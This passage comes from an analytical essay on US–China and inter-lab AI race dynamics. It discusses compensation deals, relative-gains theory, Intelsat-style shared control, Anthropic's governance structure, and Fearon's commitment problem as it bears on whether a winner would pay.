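Now suppose a competitor cares only about how much it has compared with its rival. The thousandfold increase doesn't matter to this competitor, because it doesn't change the fraction of the total each side holds. An even chance of having nearly everything or nearly nothing is worth half the total, so the competitor won't accept less than half. If its rival feels the same way, an even split is the only deal both will accept, and neither gains from it unless the race itself is dangerous.

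Most competitors presumably care about both wealth and relative position. The table measures wealth in doublings and relative position as a share of the total, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them with different weights.

| Weight on relative position | Guaranteed share worth as much as an even chance of everything |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 75% | 38% |
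| 100% | 50% |

Two competitors that gave equal weight to wealth and position would each need only 22%, so they would still have plenty to bargain over. But Bostrom's suggested limit of around 20% on each country's stake in a leading AI company would be just below that.

The danger of racing creates some room for a deal, even between rivals who care only about position. If racing brings a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves nobody with anything, an even chance of winning is worth only 40% of the total, so each side could accept any share above that.

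### The relative-gains debate

Political scientists spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about how much states care about such comparisons. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that a state may turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more, because the partner could become an enemy later. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

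where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap bothers it. Suppose a deal gives China 20 and the United States 80. If k is 1 for China, the deal scores 20 − 60, or −40. China would rather that nobody gained anything.

Duncan Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that the problem shrinks quickly when more states are involved. Suppose China compares itself equally with nine countries, including the United States, and the other eight get nothing from the deal. China falls 60 behind the United States but moves 20 ahead of each of the others, so it gains about 11 on the nine on average. The same deal now scores about 31.

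The AI race between states looks much like Snidal's hard case. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier of AI.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why a state might care about gaining less than its partner. In Powell's model, states want only to be well off themselves. But if war would do so little harm to the attacker that it is a real option, a state can use its larger gains from a deal to attack its partner, and cooperation collapses. The same states can cooperate despite unequal gains when war would be too harmful to be a real option.

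This suggests that the United States and China could share AI's benefits most easily while each can still inflict terrible damage on the other. Sharing would become much harder if AI seemed likely to make a first strike safe.

Whether a laggard accepts an unequal deal also depends on how quickly an AI lead turns into military strength. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If those other factors slow the process, the laggard has more time to respond and less reason to refuse the deal.

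### Four fears that money does not answer

Dividends help a government that fears conquest or coercion only if it can spend them on an adequate defense, and the winner may not allow that. A winner that can disable the loser's army or shut down its power grid can also take the dividends back. Giving both sides votes and vetoes over the most powerful systems would address this fear more directly.

Other people might object to the winner's ideology even if they expected to be safe and rich. A yearly payment will not compensate someone who thinks a rival government would use AI to end political freedom everywhere. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this person's enmity is close to 1.

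A competitor may also believe that its rival would build unsafe AI, and a share of the winner's profits is worthless if the winner's system kills everyone. Inspections and common safety standards would ease this fear more than a payment would, and they might be easier to negotiate, since the rival also wants to survive. But if each side thinks it is the more careful one, both may race to keep the other from building unsafe AI first.

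Finally, countries and founders may want the status of being first. A payment doesn't give the loser that status, and might even make defeat more humiliating by leaving the loser dependent on the winner. Sharing credit could help. In 1963 President Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Neither country would have come second, but the joint mission never happened.

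### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

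The statement thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Someone who would stop if everyone else did needs proof that the others have stopped. Compensation could still help by giving the others less reason to cheat.

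Pressure on the companies grew in September. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. On September 12, Amodei published a three-step plan in which each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call to slow down, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

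Unlike a sharing deal, which is meant to make a worse position bearable, Amodei's plan was meant to slow the race while preserving the leader's position. He wrote that coordination could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China. China would have to accept a slower pace and second place without compensation for either.

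The American government was not interested in slowing AI development. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*). On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

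### Reasons for racing that a payment would not answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two reasons for refusing to pause: China would not pause, and if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. A verified agreement could in principle address the first reason. But if he meant the second literally, no payment from a victorious China could be large enough to compensate the United States.

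Trump has not said what the winner of the race would gain, so it is harder to tell what would satisfy him. A deal could divide markets and investment between the two countries but could not put both in first place.

Anthropic's *2028* paper raises three of the four fears. It argues that AI could let authoritarian governments repress their citizens without relying on human enforcers, that AI will shape the military balance, and that China's labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Money from China would not address any of these concerns, though better testing there could reduce the last one.

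The paper recommends that the United States and its allies secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. Anthropic says a close race would make companies less careful, which fits the race models. It also says talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. But seeking such a lead gives China a reason to catch up before negotiating. It also conflicts with the idea of agreeing on terms while nobody knows who will win.

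Anthropic also objects to calling the competition a race, because there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won. If so, a deal that pays out when somebody wins might never pay out. The deal would instead have to require regular payments to whoever was behind at the time.

Amodei's own reasons have been fairly consistent. In early 2025, ChinaTalk quoted him as saying that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made export controls "even more existentially important". In January 2026 he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November he was proposing legal speed limits on AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he still rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A share of China's profits would not relieve this ideological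 fear.

Chinese officials mostly questioned the motives of those asking for a slowdown. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Neither response explains what China would want in return for slowing down.

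George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power. If Chen is right, China wants a stronger position relative to other countries, and a payment that left the balance unchanged would not provide it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that both countries want to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over them. Money would do little to protect the recipient from that unless it could be used to build the recipient's own supply of chips.

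### Reasons that a payment might answer

Some of China's complaints are about being shut out of markets and technology. It has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Guo called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" in remarks carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In response, a deal could include market access, a share of revenue or cheap use of American models. Making such an offer would be one way to find out whether officials are using the language of fairness to hide concerns about power.

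Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described mixed motives in a blog post that spread widely in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI from other companies would end his career even if he stopped working on it, so he had no choice but to join the arms race. Compensation could address his fear of losing his career. But Liu also wants everyone to have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. His fear of Anthropic resembles Amodei's fear of China, though he speaks for himself and not for DeepSeek.

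Critics in both countries think the American companies are racing for money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says they are competing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. People's Daily (2026) makes a similar accusation in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

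These critics mean to discredit Amodei, but if they are right, a sharing deal should be easier to arrange, because a company that wanted only money should accept a large enough stake in its rival's success.

Commercial motives probably matter more in the race between American AI companies than in the race between Washington and Beijing. Amodei's objection to authoritarian states gives Anthropic no reason to beat OpenAI, though some employees may distrust the other company's approach to safety and some founders may want to be first. Compensation therefore has a better chance of working among the American labs, although antitrust law makes it hardest to arrange there.

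## Sharing control instead of wealth

A competitor that closes its own AI program gives up its best defense against a winner that later turns hostile. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one possible future in which little changes after the first AGI, partly because competitors soon catch up. A competitor that has closed its program can't rely on catching up, so it may want a say in how the winner uses AI before it agrees to stop.

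A say in the winning company's decisions can also protect a country's share of the profits. Suppose a country closes its program in return for 20% of the company's profits. The company could sell its services to its own government at cost, which would leave little profit to share. It could also issue new shares until the 20% became 2%. The country's income would be much safer if the country could veto both moves.

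But a veto can only block changes. It protects a payment that arrives automatically unless the members vote to change it, but not one that the winner has to approve each year. A country with a veto over new training runs can prevent a more dangerous system from being trained, but it can't use that veto to shut down an existing one.

### Forms that control can take

The mildest form of shared control is a seat on the winner's board. Before Anthropic went public, common shareholders could elect two of its seven directors, preferred shareholders one, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the other four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A rival with one of these seats would hear about the company's plans early, but the other six directors could outvote it. Even this would be legally awkward between American companies, because the Clayton Act generally bars a person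 from being a director of two competitors.

A deal can also give each member votes in proportion to its stake, or a veto over certain decisions regardless of its stake. In 2025 the U.S. government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it block decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let a laggard block the training or deployment of a more powerful system.

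Nine countries could share custody of the model weights by encrypting them and splitting the key so that any six countries, but no fewer, could unlock them together. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The harder problem is that chips need the unlocked weights to run the model, so the country hosting the data center might copy them then. The other countries could hold a kill switch for the data center, but this works only if the host can't disconnect it.

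Finally, developers can build rules into the AI itself, for example by training it to refuse to help any member attack another. Such a rule could work even when nobody has time to call a vote. However, the other members would have to check that the training had worked and that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty, and researchers can't yet check either of these reliably. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the AI.

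### What 20% of the votes can do

Bostrom's open global investment model might let a foreign country own around 20% of the leading AI company. If the shares carry ordinary votes, the country's power depends on how the other owners' votes are divided and how many votes a decision needs. With 20% of the votes, it could block a proposal on its own only if the proposal needed more than 80% to pass.

| Votes of the other two members | Votes needed to pass a proposal | What the member with 20% can do |
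|---|---|---|
| 52% and 28% | More than half | Nothing, because the largest member decides alone |
| 52% and 28% | Two-thirds | Help the largest member pass a proposal, but not block one alone |
| 52% and 28% | 85% | Block anything |
| 40% and 40% | More than half | As much as either of the others, because any two can win |

Under the two-thirds rule, the largest member needs only one partner and can choose whichever asks for less. The members with 20% and 28% therefore have equal power, and the largest member can outvote either one by making a deal with the other.

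The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions. The United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block those decisions alone.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat is an unusually close precedent for sharing control of a valuable technology. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends it as a model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

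Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, based on its international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support for these.

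If the members couldn't agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. If the other three allies sided with the United States, the European countries could then delay a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies got this influence despite having little leverage. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. The United States still wanted partners, because it hoped to win goodwill in its competition with the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The allies accepted a ban on separate regional systems, which they could not yet have built, in exchange for votes and free access to Intelsat's technical information.

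The United States also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and it did. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40%. American officials had expected their technical lead to shrink, so they traded later influence for speed and early control. Forethought points out that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might be less willing to make that trade.

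In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat called Intersputnik, which stayed small. The Soviet Union never had to choose between its own program and a minority vote in Intelsat, so Intelsat is better evidence that a leader will share control with allies than that a leader can persuade its main rival to stop.

### Forethought's plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

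Other countries, including China, could buy equity and join later. Countries that stayed out would still benefit if they did no frontier training. They would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

Ordinary decisions would need more than half the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The table assumes that all the equity carries votes.

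| Group | Equity | Power over ordinary decisions | Power over major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Decides alone | Can block, but not pass alone |
| The other eight founders | 15% in total | None without the United States | Any four can block |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% in total | None without the United States | Cannot block without others |
| Later investors | 23% in total | None without the United States | Cannot block without others |

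Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the values it can give the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. One of the limits would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. The list doesn't include starting a training run, although a general policy on scaling AI up responsibly would need two-thirds of the votes. A country that feared a sudden leap in AI capabilities inside the project would want a veto over training too.

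The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders, which could let the United States make every major decision alone. Companies may buy equity in the project but get no votes. If they bought the entire 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which would be enough to decide alone. With the founders' requirement, it would still need five allies.

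The plan protects American allies much better than it protects China. If China bought the entire 23%, it would still be well short of the third of the votes it would need to block a major decision. Even if every other country outside the founding group voted with China, together they would have 33%, just short of a third. But New Zealand and three other founders could block the same decision with a few percent of the equity.

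The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be in the other founding countries, and each founder's leaders could use the kill switches. If technically feasible, the founders would also split the encrypted weights among themselves, and unlocking the weights would require six founders to agree.

MacAskill, who wrote the plan, concedes in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips. He has also become more doubtful about having an international project at all, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to solve alignment.

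### Anthropic's founders keep control without the wealth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity but have arranged to keep control of most shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its public offering at $83 a share. At that price, the founders' shares are worth about $139 billion and their pledges about $112 billion. If they give that much away, they will together own roughly 2% of the company.

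Anthropic's October filing with regulators describes a single Class F share, owned by the founders' holding company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders keep these votes however many ordinary shares they give away, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot dilute them by selling more stock. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

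A rival could therefore buy every share on the stock market and still lose nearly every vote. But if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so a rival with a large stake might decide the outcome. Lichtenberg reports that Google and Amazon mostly hold shares that carry no votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, which limits the founders' control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

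The risk for a losing competitor is that a winner can promise away most of its money and keep control of whether to pay. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the filing calls the founders' pledges voluntary and revocable. Anthropic's trust also has no claim on profits, but it elects most of the directors. A sharing deal could give a rival a similar share, which would carry substantial power over the winner without taking any of its investors' profits.

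### What joint control could cost

If several members have vetoes, they may be unable to agree on anything. In the example with an 85% threshold, each of the three members can block any proposal. Deadlock might be good for safety when it delays training a more powerful model, but not when it delays repairing a dangerous one. An outside competitor could also catch up while the members argued. Intelsat's 60-day rule is one way to reduce deadlock. Another would be to let any member order a short pause and require a vote to extend it.

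Adding members also adds people who could leak or steal the technology. A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard or impossible to stop AGI from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. A rival outside that group could still have votes, but to vote well it would need to see test results and plans, some of which might help it compete.

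The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to share votes rather than model weights. Sharing votes could reduce the laggard's enmity without shrinking the leader's lead. Sharing weights would also shrink the lead, as a gift of chips would, and this could cancel the gain in safety.

Sharing control with an authoritarian government could make that government more powerful at home and abroad. If China had a veto over the AI's values, it could block a rule against helping the police track dissidents. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because each member would demand protection against domination by the others. But such a coalition would leave out the rival whose restraint matters most. One compromise would give China a veto over using the AI against other countries, but no say over the AI's values.

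A single project might also have no rival capable of stopping it. Forethought sees a temporary monopoly as an advantage, because a project without close competitors could pause for several months without losing its lead. It also acknowledges that centralizing AI development could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. Dividing the votes, data centers and weights among several governments would make it harder for one of them to seize the project, but would do little to protect everyone else if those governments abused their power together.

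### Giving everyone AI instead

Some people would rather spread powerful AI widely than put it under joint control. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, is one of them. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing model weights would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A country that has the weights can run the AI without anyone's permission, so it doesn't have to trust the winner to respect its votes.

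Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back if the AI turns out to be dangerous, and terrorists can use them too. Wide access also leaves a lot of inequality. A country with a tenth as many chips as the winner can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model, and the winner may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Wide access looks best if AI progress is gradual and AI helps defenders more than attackers, while joint control looks better if one new system could suddenly threaten everyone. A project could combine the two by releasing models that its members judged safe and keeping the others under joint control. Under Forethought's plan, members could release weights by a two-thirds vote with the consent of six founders.

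### Which rivals might accept which mixture

A company that mainly wants money might accept shares without ordinary voting rights, as long as it could stop the winner from diluting them or moving the profits elsewhere. A company that distrusts the winner's approach to safety would probably care more about seeing test results and being able to delay deployment. A leader that already planned to be careful could grant these safety rights without giving up much.

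Countries with no realistic chance of building frontier AI have little bargaining power, so they would probably have to settle for money and access. Countries that supply essential equipment can ask for more. The Netherlands, for example, might get a real vote by threatening to withhold the machines that print advanced chips. The United States would keep control of ordinary decisions under an arrangement like Intelsat's, so it might accept one.

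China seems unlikely to close its AI program in exchange for a minority stake that can't block anything. The United States seems just as unlikely to give China a veto over American AI while it believes it is ahead. Both might find it easier to keep their own programs and accept narrower limits, such as a ban on using AI to attack each other's nuclear forces. Each would still be able to respond in some way if the other cheated, at least until one gained a decisive advantage.

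If both governments came to think racing was likely to end in disaster, they might go further and give each other a veto over their largest training runs. Neither would have to accept second place in a joint project, and both would give up the same freedom. But the country that was ahead would give up more in practice, so it would probably agree only if it feared the next system more than losing its lead.

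## The case that a winner would not pay

The race models assume that the winner pays. Skeptics think that a winner with a decisive advantage would keep everything, and that laggards, who can foresee this, will refuse to slow down.

### How a shift in power defeats a good bargain

The argument comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when some division of the disputed land or wealth would always leave both sides better off than a destructive war. Sometimes they miss that division because each side hides or exaggerates its strength. But Fearon showed that they can also miss it when they understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy, if one side knows that the other will soon be strong enough to demand better terms.

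In an example that follows the logic of Powell's model, two states share benefits worth 10 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year, which makes the whole stream worth 100. War would destroy a fifth of that. The states are evenly matched, so each can expect 40 from fighting, while a peaceful even split would give each 50.

Now suppose that from next year on, one state would have a 90% chance of winning a war. It could then expect 72 from fighting and would never settle for less, so its rival could get at most 28. The most the rising state can credibly offer today is all of this year's benefits, worth 10, plus the 28 from next year on, which is worth 25.2 today. The total of 35.2 is less than the 40 its rival can expect from fighting now, so the rival attacks. Both would have been better off with the even split, but the rising state could not commit to it.

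Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than avoiding war would save. In the example, the rising state's strength next year is worth 64.8 to it today. That is 24.8 more than it could get by fighting now, while avoiding the war saves only 20.

The weaker state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion because, Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. In 1914 German leaders were worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." A stronger Russia would have pushed harder because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war on its own, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

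### Working backward from the day payment falls due

Instead of making a deal, a laggard in an AI race can keep racing, which is less drastic than going to war. But the laggard faces the same problem.

If the winner has a decisive advantage when the money is due, nobody can make it pay, so it will keep the money if it prefers to. The laggard can foresee this when the agreement is signed, so it treats the promise as worthless and keeps racing. The leader expects this and races too, even though both would have preferred a deal that the winner kept.

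States keep many of their promises because they will have to deal with each other again. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that sanctions and a bad reputation mean little to a state that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word. Power might also shift very fast, because automated AI research could quickly widen a small lead.

A leader might break the deal before it has won. In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they race, the winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, both prefer the even split as long as each has between an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. By the same arithmetic, a leader that became more than 92% sure of winning would want to break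 the deal, even though it had gladly signed at even odds.

### How sure the laggard has to be

Suppose a laggard has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 24, to the laggard. The leader offers it 30 to hold back, which would reduce the risk of disaster to 5%. If the laggard were certain of being paid, the offer would be worth 0.95 × 30, or 28.5. If it thinks the chance of payment is p, the offer is worth 28.5p, so it should accept only if

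28.5p > 24, or in other words p > 84%

The leader would also gain from the deal, since it expects 0.95 × 70, or 66.5, from the deal and 0.7 × 0.8 × 100, or 56, from racing. The only obstacle is the laggard's doubt that the winner would pay. The table shows how changing one number in the example affects the confidence the laggard needs.

| Case | What racing is worth to the laggard | What a certain payment is worth | Chance of payment needed |
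|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 24 | 28.5 | 84% |
| The leader offers 40 | 24 | 38 | 63% |
| Racing carries a 50% risk of disaster | 15 | 28.5 | 53% |
| The laggard has a 10% chance of winning | 8 | 28.5 | 28% |
| The laggard has a 40% chance of winning | 32 | 28.5 | Even certainty is not enough |

A laggard with little chance of winning can accept a fairly doubtful promise because it gives up little in return. The strongest laggards, whose restraint matters most, need the most confidence that the winner will pay.

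The leader can make up for some of the laggard's doubt about being paid by offering more. But a leader that intends to pay would rather race than offer more than about 41, and even with an offer of that size, the laggard needs to be 62% sure of being paid. A leader that doesn't intend to pay can offer 90 as easily as 30, so a very generous offer might make the laggard more suspicious.

Holding back also weakens the laggard's position. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was that it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Pausing an AI program is a similar concession. A year's pause might reduce the laggard's chance of winning if it resumed from 30% to 10%. Racing would then be worth only 8 to it, so the leader could cut its offer from 30 to 10 and the laggard would do better to accept,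 provided it still believed it would be paid.

### A company has a state above it

If a company wins, courts can order it to pay, and the state can enforce the orders. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with windfall profits might bribe or threaten officials, and they say their clause probably can't solve the problem of a company deliberately flouting its commitments.

In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), Leike, an AI safety researcher, says that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. His figure fits a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, the company would owe about $2 trillion in today's economy, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the clause, but even this amount would fund a very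 large legal effort.

A company could also become strong enough to ignore the courts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers this less likely for a company than for a government project, because the company's home government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. The chief executive might still outwit or ignore the company's directors and largest shareholders. States and laws don't always prevent commitment problems, which Powell (2004) also finds behind coups and secessionist civil wars.

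### The state can take the company or the foreigners' shares

The government's power over the company also threatens anyone the company has promised to pay, even if its managers fully intend to keep their word. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that huge profits combined with mass unemployment could create "immense political pressure to tax or expropriate" the company's assets. That pressure would be strongest around the time the payments fell due. If the government took over the company, officials who had not signed the agreement would decide whether to pay.

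The U.S. Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. But Congress could tax the profits heavily instead, which requires no compensation, or forbid payments to a hostile country.

A government can also leave the company alone and take only the shares that foreigners own. The United States did something close to this during the First World War, when it seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer and auctioned it in 1918, together with the American rights to the Bayer name. The business was legitimate under American law, but that did not protect its German owners once the two countries were at war.

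A losing American company is better placed than a losing Chinese one to make an American winner pay. It can sue, lobby Congress and appeal to a public that includes its own employees and investors. A Chinese company would have to persuade American judges and politicians to let a fortune go to their country's main rival.

### Nothing stands above a state

If the winner is a state, even these protections disappear. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and no international court could force the United States to pay.

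Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if Americans seemed to benefit. They also explain why friendly gestures during the race prove little. A government that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from calming them than an honest government does, so it will make the same gestures.

Forethought suggests that other countries could keep some influence by threatening war or by withholding chipmaking equipment. Both would be harder to do against an alliance that included the chip suppliers. A joint project like the one modeled on Intelsat might therefore protect its members from each other but leave China with less leverage than it would have against the United States alone.

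*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It estimates that a country developing superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of then gaining a decisive advantage. Its author thinks rivals would find a share of the resulting abundance very attractive compared with risking nuclear war, if only the winner could guarantee it.

### Paying might cost the winner almost nothing

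The backward reasoning rests on the assumption that the winner would rather keep the money, but the winner may hardly miss it. The winner in the earlier example becomes a thousand times richer, which is about ten doublings, and values every doubling equally. Giving away 30% of its fortune would undo only about half of one doubling, so even a mild dislike of breaking promises could be enough to make it pay.

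The winner still needs some reason to pay, however small. Few billionaires send $100 to everyone who asks, even though they wouldn't miss the money. A low price only makes it easier for some other motive, such as honesty or pride, to be enough.

The argument that a winner would pay also assumes that the winner cares mainly about how much it has, not how far ahead it is. A government that wants to dominate its rival loses twice from each payment, because its own wealth falls and its rival's rises. The payment must also be something like money or medicine. The winner could lose a great deal by giving the loser a veto or a share of military power, so the argument is weakest for the concessions that a fearful state would value most.

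A winner with a permanent advantage could safely be generous because the loser could never use the money against it. If the advantage might fade, paying is riskier, but the winner also has to think about how its rival will treat it later.

### Breaking the promise might take many people

If a winning company or government needed its engineers, lawyers and soldiers to help break its promise to share the gains, enough of them might refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the U.S. military, and Google decided not to renew it.

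The risk that staff would refuse to cooperate could make a winner pay only if the winner still depended on them and they cared about a promise to a rival. AI might replace many of them, and the systems that give a winner a decisive advantage are also the most likely to do so. American engineers who wouldn't help conquer China might be willing to let a payment to China lapse.

As with a veto, requiring many people to agree protects a payment that flows automatically but endangers one that Congress has to approve every year. Approval may not guarantee payment. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled most programs of USAID, then the main American aid agency, though Congress had approved the money.

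Internal divisions can also make a state less reliable. Powell describes how factions that can't commit to sharing power at home may take their country into a war that a united government would have avoided.

### Values and reputation might outlast the race

Patell and Guest don't think a winner's concern for its reputation is enough by itself to make its promise credible. They do think reputation would retain some value even for a state with a decisive advantage, which might prefer being "a beacon of prosperity" to ruling as a tyrant. The winner's leaders might also keep the promise because they believe in keeping promises or want people to admire them.

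But the laggard may not need to be certain that the winner would pay. Patell and Guest note that rivals may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one and whether it would abuse it. In the 84% example, suppose the laggard thinks the winner has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and will certainly pay without one. The laggard should then accept if it thinks a winner with a decisive advantage would pay at least 68% of the time. If the chance of a decisive advantage is only 20%, that threshold falls to 21%.

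Whether the winner pays depends on the character of whoever is in charge when the payment is due. Elections and boardroom fights can replace the people who signed the agreement, and power can change those who remain. No official has ever held as much power as the winner's leaders would, so Patell and Guest expect rivals to assume the worst. Organizations can also abandon commitments in more ordinary circumstances. After the Maven protests, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

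The laggard also has to believe that the leader has good character, and a rival government is the least likely to believe this. The argument from values should work better between two American companies whose founders and researchers know each other than between the American and Chinese governments.

### Power might arrive slowly

In Powell's theory, bargains break down when the shift in power is both large and fast. In the earlier example of two states sharing benefits worth 100, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumped from 50% to 90% in a year. If it rose only to 55%, its rival could still expect 36 from fighting next year, so the rising state would have to leave it at least that much, which is worth 32.4 today. If the rising state also hands over this year's benefits of 10, its rival gets 42.4, more than the 40 it can expect from fighting now. The rising state can keep making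 similar offers each year as its power grows.

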